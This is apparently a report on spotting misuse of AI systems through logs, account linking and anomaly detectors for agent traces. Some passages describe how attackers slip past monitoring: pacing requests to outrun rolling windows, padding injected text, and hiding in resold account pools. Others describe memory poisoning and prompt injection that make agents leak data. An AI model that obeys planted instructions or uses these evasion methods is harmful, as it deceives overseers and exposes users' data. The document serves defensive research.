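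Another advantage of large units is that there are fewer of them. If the earlier example's 10 million sessions a day came from 1 million accounts, scoring accounts instead of sessions at a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. Each alarm would take longer to check, though, because the analyst has to read an account's whole day of sessions. A company can score several kinds of unit at once, as long as it counts the false alarms from all of them.

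### Addresses, accounts and people

Radford and colleagues grouped flows by address pair and hour, and later compared five grouping rules. Grouping by pair suits network traffic because a connection has two ends, and each pair of computers tends to have its own pattern of traffic. In an AI company's log, every request goes to the same company, so grouping by customer and provider is the same as grouping by customer.

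A closer equivalent would be an account paired with the outside system its agent works on. This would group everything an agent did to the clinic's server, even if the intruder spread the work over a week. But it would hide an intruder who tried fifty clinics once each, because each attempt would fall into a separate small group. Grouping by account would catch that, much as grouping flows by source address shows that one computer is contacting thousands of others.

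Neither an address nor an account reliably identifies a person. An office or a mobile network can put hundreds of people behind one internet address, and a laptop gets a new address when its owner moves from home to a café. Criminals also rent residential proxies, which pass their traffic through ordinary households' connections. An account looks like better evidence because somebody had to register and usually pay for it, but Anthropic's September threat report gives examples of the link failing in every direction:

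- One operator can have thousands of accounts, opened with false identities and stolen cards.
- One account can serve many people. A reseller's account carried tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers within days, and one of them spent about an hour on it drafting a grant application for research on poxviruses.
- The traffic on an account may not be its owner's. A hacktivist rotated stolen API keys so that the campaign's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

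The reseller's account is a bad unit for an anomaly detector to analyze because a dozen strangers' work has no common pattern to learn, and the hour of virology is a small part of the total. Splitting the account into sessions would isolate that hour, but would also separate it from whatever the same customer did the day before.

### Linking accounts

A company can look for one operator behind many accounts by checking whether the accounts share details such as payment cards, addresses, timing or wording. A match on a rarer detail is stronger evidence. If an operator's accounts always share some detail, and a fraction p of unrelated accounts have it too, a match multiplies the odds of a common operator by 1/p.

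Suppose one in a million pairs of accounts has a common operator. If two accounts share an address that one account in 200 uses, the probability that they have a common operator rises to only about 0.02%. If they instead share a payment card that one account in a million uses, it rises to 50%. If they share both, and the two details are independent, it rises to 99.5%.

Accounts that share a card and a connection may belong to a family or a small firm, so the link alone doesn't show misuse. Mistaken links can also spread. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a popular VPN address with C, a program that treats every shared detail as a link will group all three with everyone else who uses that VPN. Any real campaign is then hard to find among so many unrelated accounts.

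### The distillation campaigns

Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of covertly distilling Claude, Anthropic's model. They had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each a request with its answer.

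| Company | Exchanges | What linked the accounts or identified the operator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods; metadata traced to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

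The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic gives a sample prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. A business could have written it for legitimate reasons, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

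The companies bought access through proxy services, which resell it from large pools of accounts and replace any account that gets banned. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. This makes the campaign hard to detect, because each account carries too little of it and the pool as a whole includes too much unrelated traffic.

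Later campaigns differed greatly in how many exchanges they ran through each account. The averages below divide the number of exchanges by the number of accounts in Anthropic's September report, and assume that the operators spread requests evenly.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
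| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

A simple count of requests could flag many of Alibaba's accounts. Alibaba also added the same instruction to every request to make the model write out its reasoning, so a search for repeated text would have connected the accounts. Moonshot's accounts are much harder to detect because the company was passing its own customers' questions to Claude and showing them the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Six questions a day from real people are normal in both number and content, and the text need not contain anything that links one account to another.

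### What a detector could have found

An unsupervised detector that compared accounts could probably have found DeepSeek's synchronised traffic. It would count each account's requests per minute, subtract the daily rhythm shared by all customers in the same time zone, and look for accounts whose traffic still rises and falls together. Finding shared payment methods requires only a database lookup. The embeddings of repeated prompts would form a tight cluster.

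Each of these signals can also have harmless causes. An insurer's application may send the same instruction with a million different claims, and its accounts may all become active at nine. A detector could flag such a group, but an analyst would need to know who the customers are to tell whether they have a legitimate reason to act alike.

MiniMax is a harder case. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A detector would easily register the change, but many honest customers also switch on release day, when baselines are least reliable. The move would stand out only if accounts already linked by other evidence switched together, and faster than comparable customers.

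Investigators had to identify the companies, because a baseline of ordinary use doesn't show that metadata matches a senior employee's public profile or that a burst of requests fits a competitor's product plans. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own systems. Moonshot also used several types of account and ways of access, which Anthropic says made the coordination harder to detect.

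Anthropic does not say which signal first exposed each campaign, so its description does not show that anomaly detection alone would have found them. Anthropic has since built classifiers for distillation and tools for finding coordinated accounts, so distillation is no longer a new kind of misuse to it.

Attribution also helps with enforcement. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so more than one company can use even a correctly linked group of accounts. The move is still useful evidence, because a detector could look for accounts whose traffic starts to resemble a banned group's just after the ban.

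Anthropic studied 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, using the account as the unit of analysis. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic concluded that orchestration now distinguishes high-risk actors from low-risk ones better than technical skill does, which is a reason to look at how requests fit together.

### An operation against fifty organisations

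Anthropic's September report also describes an espionage operation in which Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly fifty organisations, including schools, retailers, energy companies and government agencies. A lead agent divided the work among many sub-agents running at the same time. The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could continue where an old one had ended. Some of the work continued while the operators were away.

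Anthropic has not published the traces, but the description is enough to sketch their shape:

| Part of the operation | Likely appearance in a log |
|---|---|
| The lead agent | One long trace with many delegations and few actions of its own |
| The sub-agents | Many short traces that start together and follow similar steps |
| The saved records | Sessions that begin by loading the same notes |
| The targets | One operator connected with dozens of unrelated organisations |

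A detector that scored each sub-agent separately would process short, repetitive traces of a kind that sequence models tend to rate as normal. Each trace might also look like part of an authorised security test. Linking every sub-agent to the lead agent would show how the work was delegated, but the detector would still have to combine many sessions to count the targets.

Legitimate work can produce the same patterns. Software companies run many agents overnight and have them load project notes in the morning, and a security firm may well test fifty clients. The number of unrelated targets is the most promising signal here, because a company can check it against a register of authorised testers. To count targets, though, the detector needs the inputs to the agents' tools from all the sessions at once.

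### Keeping the logs

Under zero data retention, an AI company analyses each request and answer as it handles them, then discards the text. Many regulated businesses require this. Misusers can exploit it because a detector has no history of requests to combine. Anthropic reports that a platform giving virologists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude used a zero-retention service to hide the content of their requests. Some of the virologists' work involved making viruses more dangerous.

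Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by April 2026 the company had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A new retention rule took effect in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that customers who previously had zero retention must let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days if they want to use these models. It gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A filter that checks each variation separately and keeps no record of it cannot detect the series.

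Anthropic expected its data retention rule to be unpopular. Axios quotes a company risk report that calls the rule a real risk to the business, especially if competitors did not follow. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data with Anthropic would break privacy rules, including the EU's GDPR. Customers also told Anthropic that they would have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts if a new company held their data.

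Long histories also pose a more general privacy risk. A month of someone's requests can reveal an illness, a planned merger or a search for a new job that no single request would reveal. Detection across requests depends on this same property, so a log that makes hidden misuse easier to find also reveals more about everyone else. A longer history also exposes more information if someone steals it.

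The first answer was to restrict access. Anthropic says its staff cannot read retained conversations by default, and that only a small group of approved reviewers can open one, for example after an automated flag. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. These rules limit casual snooping, but the customer still has to trust Anthropic with the text.

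### Customers who keep their own logs

Anthropic's second answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the text in the customer's own cloud storage under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped design the system. Automated systems scan a rolling window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials, so no Anthropic employee has to read the traffic.

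The public beta opened on November 23. For each suspected threat, the system creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The customer's security team then examines the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic still keeps other customers' data for 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this applies to every model in this class up to Fable 5.2, although eligible businesses can have zero retention for a limited time while they move to the new system.

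OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI announced in August. It looks for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The text stays with the customer or is stored on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to share the text.

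In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as disagreeing over who should hold the evidence. He says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted customers to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position. OpenAI still keeps ordinary business customers' logs for up to 30 days. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models, and to have people review flagged content, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

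Both systems should work well against stolen keys, because the customer is the victim and knows what its own staff were doing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own, and that customers now have to staff the alert queue, so they also have to handle the false alarms.

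They are much weaker if the customer is the misuser. The virology platform would almost certainly not have reported itself, and Anthropic would have little to investigate if a Safety Case contained no prompts. With OpenAI's category and severity, the provider would at least know that something was wrong. Both companies decide which businesses are eligible, and this should keep out most fraudulent accounts, but the platform's users reached Claude through partners with zero retention.

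Separate storage also makes it harder to compare customers. An operator who sends a few requests through each of fifty businesses leaves a small part of the pattern in each business's storage. Neither company's announcement describes searching for similar text across customers' storage. If the provider keeps payment details and connection data, these could still link the accounts.

A newer product, Private Inference, may restrict the provider further. OpenAI began testing it in November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The product processes prompts inside isolated hardware so that OpenAI cannot read them. Any detector that needs the text would have to run inside that hardware too.

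### What a rolling window misses

An attacker can avoid detection by sending requests slowly, because a rolling window drops its oldest days as new ones arrive. At 20 requests a day, the whole 400-request campaign fits in a 30-day window, and a detector that had linked the accounts would have an 82% chance of raising an alarm. At five a day, a window holds only 150 requests, and the chance of an alarm in any one window falls to 26%. At one a day, it is about 2%.

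Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not published the length of the window in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards or argued that detection requires 30 days in particular. Keeping the length secret makes it harder for an attacker to choose a pace that avoids detection, but it also stops customers from working out what the system could miss.

Spies can spread their requests over a long period more easily than distillers, who want millions of answers before their next model release. The operators who targeted fifty organisations had saved their target lists and credentials, so they could have paused for two months and resumed. A defender with 30 days of logs would then have had no record of the first half of the operation.

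Deleting text also prevents a company from searching for earlier cases of misuse. Suppose an analyst first recognises the inheritance fraud in October. If the company keeps text for 30 days, it can search for other cases from September but not from spring, and it cannot tell whether the fraud is new or a year old. This matters most for novel misuse, because nobody knew what to look for when the older text was still available.

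Gogia makes the underlying point that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time. It need not remember the text. A company could keep one running total per account, a method that statisticians call a cumulative sum:

new total = max(0, old total + score of the latest request − 0.1)

Harmless requests have an average score of 0 and lower the total by 0.1 each on average, though it can't fall below 0. Requests from the campaign have an average score of 0.2 and raise the total by 0.1 each on average. If one account made all 400 requests, its total would reach about 40, whereas a harmless account's total would be above 35 only about one time in 1,000. The pace of the requests makes no difference, because the total changes only when a request arrives.

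The attacker can still hide by adding harmless requests, but it takes many. With nine harmless requests for each harmful one, the average score falls to 0.02, and the total would be above 35 less than one time in 200. A total per account also can't detect campaigns spread over many accounts unless the company links the accounts and adds up their scores. An analyst who receives the alarm would have the total and perhaps the last 30 days of text, which may not be enough to judge whether the alarm is correct. A permanent suspicion score is also a record about a customer, who might object to it as much as to the stored text.

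A company could keep richer summaries, such as the number of unrelated organisations an agent has contacted or the embedding of each request. Counts reveal little private information, but they only help with questions somebody thought to ask beforehand. Embeddings could help find a fraud that nobody recognised at the time, but they retain much of the text's meaning, so keeping them brings back part of the privacy problem that deletion was meant to solve.

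## Detectors built for agent logs and how they were tested

Researchers have built several detectors specifically for AI agent logs. Most score one trace at a time, so they could not connect forty accounts that each send one letter, though they might catch a hijacked agent or a single harmful session. Their published scores are high, but how much those scores mean depends on how the detectors were tested. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and concluded that claims drawn from such logs have to match the evidence and how researchers validated it.

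The usual measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A detector with an F1 score of 1 catches all misuse and raises no false alarms. The detector in the first section was run on 1,000 sessions, 20 of which were misuse. It had a precision of 23% and a detection rate of 75%, which gives an F1 of 0.36. If half of the sessions had been misuse, the same detector would have had a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.83. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common misuse was in the test.

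### Learning from normal traces

TraceAegis, designed by Liu and colleagues, splits a trace into short units and checks them in two steps. It gives every tool a level based on where the tool appears in normal traces. In their clinic agent, the tool that lists symptom keywords is on the top level, the tool that recommends departments is below it, and the 18 departments share the bottom level because the agent can consult them in any order. TraceAegis raises an alarm if a new trace contains a unit that never occurred in normal traces. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares their content with rules it has summarised from normal traces, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

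Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on this agent and on one that handles purchase requests for a carmaker, both simulated. They collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence of tools. The other half had a familiar sequence but the wrong content. For example, the agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.97 for the clinic and 0.93 for purchasing. DeepSeek-V3 on its own reached 0.85 and 0.84.

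In the purchasing test, TraceAegis detected all 150 unfamiliar sequences and 130 of the 150 familiar ones. With a smaller language model, Gemma 3, it still detected every unfamiliar sequence but only 64 of the familiar ones. Checking the order of tools therefore seems to depend little on the language model, at least for an agent with a fixed routine, while checking the content depends heavily on it.

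The researchers also tested TraceAegis inside a technology company, on an agent that searches code for security flaws. The company's red team, staff who act as attackers, tampered with what the agent read. Among 1,087 tool responses, TraceAegis identified 14 clearly abnormal instructions, including one to run a "security check" that collected users' data. It also flagged 132 of 140 runs in which the red team had disturbed the agent's steps. In one of these attacks, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings.

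This exercise is closer to a real deployment than the simulated tests are. But the attacks were carried out for the exercise, and the agent always works through the same five stages in the same order, so a change in order stands out far more than it would in a general-purpose assistant. Liu and colleagues do not report how many normal runs raised an alarm.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, combined two ways of judging a trace. One network turns the user's task into a vector of 128 numbers. A recurrent network reads the agent's steps in order, compresses them into another vector of the same length and tries to rebuild the steps from it. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

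loss = max(0, distance to own trace − distance to another trace + 1) + 0.5 × rebuilding error

The detector measures distances from the task's vector. The first part of the loss pulls each task towards its own trace and away from the traces of other tasks, while the rebuilding error trains the network to represent well-formed sequences. If the clerk asks for a list of invoices and the agent pays one, the trace may be well formed but should lie some distance from the task. F1 on the validation data was 0.82 with task matching alone, 0.75 with rebuilding alone and 0.92 with both, which supports the idea that a detector for agents should take the task into account.

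For the main test, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three out-of-place steps into each of 836 normal traces, and mixed these with 1,000 unaltered ones. In a telecoms task, for instance, GPT-5 added a search for new apps to download. The last row of the table follows from the numbers of altered and unaltered traces and is not from the paper.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5, asked to judge each trace | 0.95 |
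| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.69 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 |
| Flagging every trace | 0.63 |

Two of the three standard unsupervised methods did worse than a rule that flags everything. They received the average of the vectors for all steps, which dilutes the effect of a single unusual step. Trajectory Guard scored close to the language model and took 32 milliseconds per trace instead of about 600.

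The inserted steps also made the altered traces longer, so counting steps might have detected some of them, but Advani did not include that comparison. Trajectory Guard detected 86% and 92% of cases in two outside collections of attacks and failures, but neither collection contained normal traces, so a rule that flags everything would have scored 100%.

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents a whole run as a graph whose links show which step or agent passed work to which. The paper compares this to network defenders' move from examining single packets to examining flows, because some attacks are visible only across a session. One neural network processes the properties of each step, such as the tool used and whether the call succeeded, while another processes only the shape of the graph.

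To train both networks, the researchers made two kinds of copies of every normal run. Harmless copies might swap two independent steps, while broken copies might take a result from an unexpected source or extend a loop. The networks learn to place harmless copies near the original and broken ones far away. Skynet then sorts the normal runs into 150 clusters and scores a new run by its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 clusters with a single centre, Skynet's detections fell by about a third, which suggests that normal agent work takes many forms, even in simulations.

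Skynet was tested on three public collections: 111 runs from a safety benchmark, 200 runs in which agents made their own mistakes, and 497 runs with a wide range of risks. TraceAegis and other methods were also retested on the same data.

| Detector | Safety attacks detected | Agents' mistakes detected | Mixed risks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 100% | 100% | 83% | 0.9% |
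| General graph autoencoder | 99% | 99% | 84% | 2.1% |
| TraceAegis | 96% | 95% | 35% | 3.4% |
| Guardian | 100% | 100% | 18% | 0.2% |

Skynet's false positive rate is the lowest of any detector that did well on all three collections. But all the normal runs came from other datasets, which simulate household chores, science experiments and online shopping, so a detector could do very well on this test just by distinguishing between datasets. Zhang and colleagues used independent sources so that the training data and the attacks would not share a common design. That is reasonable, but they would also need to test harmless runs from the attack collections to rule out the possibility that Skynet is only detecting differences between datasets. Skynet was weakest on indirect prompt injection and agents' inherent failures in the mixed collection, where runs look most like normal work.

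### Errors instead of misuse

Many papers on "anomaly detection" for agents are about quality control. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced three kinds of fault into correct runs: wrong reasoning or actions, unnecessary steps, and carrying on when the task was already finished or impossible. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled examples to decide whether a run was faulty and which step went wrong first.

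The data contained 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. The trained model had a macro F1 of 82%, compared with 70% for the same model before training. It identified and described the faulty step correctly in 54% of cases, while every untrained model did so in less than 10%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the verifier without tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical world, then tested it on those tasks. Its macro F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% of a version that had trained on them. This is good evidence that the verifier can recognise familiar kinds of fault in an unfamiliar setting. A company looking for novel misuse already knows what its product is normally used for, so it mainly needs to recognise unfamiliar kinds of misuse in a familiar setting instead.

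A more basic difference is that misuse need not involve any of these faults. An agent that exports the sales manager's customer list in one step has made no mistake, and one that writes to forty lawyers about invented heirs may have worked very efficiently. Neither run would give TrajAD a fault to flag, but it might flag an honest clerk's agent for searching the same mailbox twice.

### A pattern that attacks share with ordinary work

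Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied one attack, in which an attacker plants an instruction in a document and the agent stores that instruction in its long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the instruction and emails information to the attacker. If the agent can reach its memory only through a tool, the log of a successful attack has to show a memory lookup before the email.

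Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks across 87 set-ups. A classifier based on this and other features of the tool calls had an AUC of 0.99. The data contained no ordinary sessions, so this score only shows how well the classifier told successful attacks from unsuccessful ones in sessions where the attacker had already planted the instruction. The data also had only 22 distinct combinations of feature values, and a lookup table of those combinations did as well as the classifier.

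In Leong's tests, the pattern flagged between 25% and 58% of harmless sessions. An agent that looks up a colleague's address before writing to them produces the same sequence of calls. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real. A rule against unfamiliar recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to people outside the company, and combining the rule with the memory pattern still flagged 45% of them.

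Leong has withdrawn an earlier version's recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter. The finding about logs still holds, because some agent frameworks insert memories directly into the model's prompt without a tool call. In one such set-up, none of 141 successful attacks showed the lookup, while all 80 successful attacks showed it when the agent had to use a tool. A company can restore the missing evidence by logging every retrieval, including those the framework makes itself. That would help an investigator trace where an instruction came from, although the lookup alone is weak evidence of whether a session is harmful.

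### How much the detectors knew in advance

To train each of these detectors, someone had to select normal traces or label examples, although the amount of work varied.

| Detector | Training data | Attacks or faults used in building it | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Normal traces | None | Attacks and wrong tool results |
| Skynet | Normal traces | Artificially broken copies | Attacks and errors |
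| Trajectory Guard | Normal traces and their tasks | Artificial anomalies, to set the threshold | Out-of-place steps |
| TrajAD | Normal and faulty traces | Labelled faults | Errors |
| Leong's classifier | Sessions after an attacker had planted an instruction | Labelled outcomes | Memory poisoning |

TraceAegis and Skynet are closest to what a defender against novel misuse could use. Both are semi-supervised, in the terms Rimmer and colleagues use for networks. Skynet's broken copies contain no real attacks, but its designers chose them to resemble the ways known attacks disturb a run, so the method still draws on some knowledge of attacks. Zhang and colleagues set Skynet's threshold using only normal runs, whereas LumiMAS needed labelled failures.

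### Old weaknesses in new tests

Network researchers learned that a detector can score well because its test was flawed. In 2022, Arp and others catalogued the pitfalls they had found in a decade of machine-learning papers from leading security conferences. *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (Biggio, 2024) summarises several of them. Researchers use data unlike those of a working system, label them inaccurately, split training and test data badly, choose weak baselines and unsuitable measures, overlook how rare attacks are, and fail to test against attackers who adapt.

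In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) looked for similar problems in eleven evaluations of detectors for agent traces, including TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard, Skynet and TrajAD.

| Missing from the evaluation | Number out of eleven |
|---|---|
| Any variation in how common attacks are | 11 |
| Attackers who adapt to the detector | 10 |
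| A measure that needs no threshold, such as AUC | 7 |
| Any test on data from another benchmark or source | 6 |
| Any test under changed conditions | 3 |

In the test sets that mixed harmless and abnormal runs, the share of abnormal runs ranged from 16% to 86%. Eight of the evaluations tested detectors under changed conditions, such as new tasks or new types of anomaly. None of the changes that Abbasi and colleagues list was simply the passage of time, so a detector could pass all of these tests and still fail after the next model release.

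In their own experiments, Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs in which some agents had been hijacked, and tested them on other runs from the same collection. These detectors learned from labelled attacks, which gave them an advantage over a detector of novel misuse. One that combined tool names with simple measures of behaviour had an AUC of 0.88. If 2% of runs were attacks, however, its precision would be only 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every attack it caught. Precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all looked unusual. The museum chemist's sessions would be in the unusual-looking group, so a company that tested its detector only on typical customers would overestimate its precision.

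A sequence model that read the tool names in order did better, with an AUC of 0.94. But when the researchers hid all the tool names, as if every tool were new, its AUC fell to 0.67 and its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. A simpler detector that ignored tool names had an AUC of 0.83 either way. The sequence model replaced each unfamiliar tool with an "unknown" token, which had never appeared in training, so it had learned nothing useful about that token. Hiding some names at random during training kept the false positive rate at or below 7%, although the AUC still fell to 0.79. This is a simple precaution for any company whose agents often get new tools.

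Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, another benchmark, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them, which used only the presence of words and word pairs in a trace, had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, partly because the program that wrote the runs used different phrases for harmless and hijacked ones. The token "2026", for example, occurred in 74% of the harmless training runs and 5% of the hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases used by the attacker were almost enough to identify the attacks. High scores on either benchmark may therefore come from recognising how its makers wrote the data.

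Some detectors also relied on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can change. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected text, the sequence model's detection rate fell from 68% to zero. They did not test whether the longer injections still fooled the agent.

A language model did much better on unfamiliar data. AlignmentCheck, a monitoring prompt that Meta released, has a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request. The model receives the agent's actions but not the tools' outputs, so text planted in those outputs cannot mislead it directly. It had an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, though Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo before release. At a 2% attack rate, however, its precision would be about 10% with Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5%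 on AgentDrift.

AlignmentCheck is a promising alternative to anomaly detection for catching hijacked agents because it needs no baseline. However, it would be of little use against deliberate misuse such as the estate fraud.

### The missing simple baseline

On network traffic, a count of token frequencies beat an LSTM overall. Very few papers on agent traces include a comparison this simple, but Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, did one for failed runs. They used 660 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In 596, the agent had failed at its task without any error message.

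| Score for each run | AUC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the model's internal activations from normal | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated cycles of actions | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Rare links in the graph of the run | 0.62 |
| Distance of the text's embedding from normal | 0.55 |
| A language model's judgment | 0.43 |

Counting the steps in a run worked better than two kinds of anomaly detector that other researchers had designed for agent runs. The step count worked mainly because agents in the airline conversations tried for longer before giving up. Its AUC was only 0.59 within the shop conversations, so a company could not rely on it everywhere.

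The best result came from activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Naagarajan and Streif recorded them just before each action and calculated how many standard deviations they were from the average of successful runs. Each run's score came from its most unusual step. On a smaller set of failures that also had no tool errors, the AUC fell to 0.62. Activations may not identify misuse equally well, since those of an agent that writes a fraudulent letter on request may be normal for writing letters.

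The text embedding's performance depended heavily on which model simulated the customers. In a related experiment, its AUC was 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.55 with another model. Tests with simulated users could therefore mislead a company about how well a text-based detector will work with real users.

### Precision with rare misuse

Three of the papers give enough information to calculate precision at lower base rates. Advani's precision and detection rate on the 1,836 test traces imply about 50 false alarms among the 1,000 unaltered traces, a false positive rate of roughly 5%. TraceAegis's published figures for the clinic imply about ten false alarms in 300 normal traces, or 3.3%. Zhang and colleagues report Skynet's false positive rate directly. The table puts these rates into the precision formula from the section on false alarms.

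| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 2% misuse | At 0.1% | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | 5% | 27% | 1.8% | 1 alarm in 5,500 |
| TraceAegis | 96% | 3.3% | 37% | 2.8% | 1 alarm in 3,400 |
| Skynet | 89% | 0.9% | 67% | 9.1% | 1 alarm in 1,000 |

The rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to the invented company with 100 cases of misuse in 10 million sessions a day. Trajectory Guard would find 91 of the 100 and raise half a million false alarms. Skynet would raise about 89,000, but that estimate is based on only five false alarms in 562 normal runs, so its true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2%.

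These estimates are optimistic because they assume that real misuse is as easy to detect as the artificial anomalies and benchmark attacks, and that real customers' activity is no more varied than the normal runs in the tests. The second assumption is plausible only for a business with one narrow agent.

### A test for novel misuse

A better test would use misuse that was unknown when the detector scored it. Suppose a company recognises the inheritance fraud in October and wants to know whether its anomaly detector could have exposed it earlier. With logs from the whole year, it could proceed as follows:

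1. Remove every label, rule and example connected with inheritance fraud from the material used to build the detector, including the material used to choose its features.
2. Train the detector on January to March, set its threshold on April, and score May to September in the order in which the sessions arrived.
3. Allow the detector 200 alarms a day, because that is how many the reviewers can read.
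4. Give the same 200 places to each rival method, including random choice, a count of rare tokens, a step count, the company's existing classifiers and a language-model reviewer.
5. Show the alarms to reviewers who do not know what kind of misuse to expect, and record the day on which one of them first recognises the fraud.

The fraudulent sessions should stay in the training logs, without labels. A real baseline would have contained them, and removing them would make the detector look better than it could have been in April.

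The company has to leave a whole family of misuse out of training, because a classifier trained on letters about invented lottery prizes might recognise letters about invented heirs as a variant. A language-model reviewer poses a similar problem, since its training data may include news reports about the fraud. The fairest test cases for the reviewer are those that became public after its training data ended.

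Delay is a better measure here than the share of fraudulent sessions detected. Once reviewers recognise one case, the company can search for the rest and train a classifier. Suppose 30 of the day's 10 million sessions belong to the fraud, each has a 1% chance of being among the 200 alarms, and a reviewer who sees one recognises it half the time. The chance of discovery on any given day is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)³⁰ ≈ 14%

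so the average wait would be about a week. With 200 sessions chosen at random, reviewers would see their first fraudulent session after more than four years on average. A detector that misses 99% of the fraudulent sessions could therefore still be very useful for discovering the fraud. By F1 or precision it would look worthless.

The calculation treats the 30 sessions as independent. If they all look alike, either several will reach the reviewers on the first day or none ever will. For the same reason, a thousand sessions from one fraudster don't count as a thousand separate tests. Leong had to withdraw claims of statistical certainty that counted every trial separately, because many of the trials shared the same set-up. The company should repeat the test with many families of misuse and count each family as one test. Even if it tested twelve families and the detector exposed six, the true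 success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 21% and 79%.

Past cases are also biased because they include only misuse that somebody eventually found, and repeating the test doesn't remove that bias. To supplement these cases, the company could have a red team invent new kinds of misuse and carry them out from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the people who run the detector. The red team would know exactly which sessions were misuse, but it would only try what it could think of. Good results on both past and planted cases would be much stronger evidence than good results on either alone.

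### Data held by AI companies

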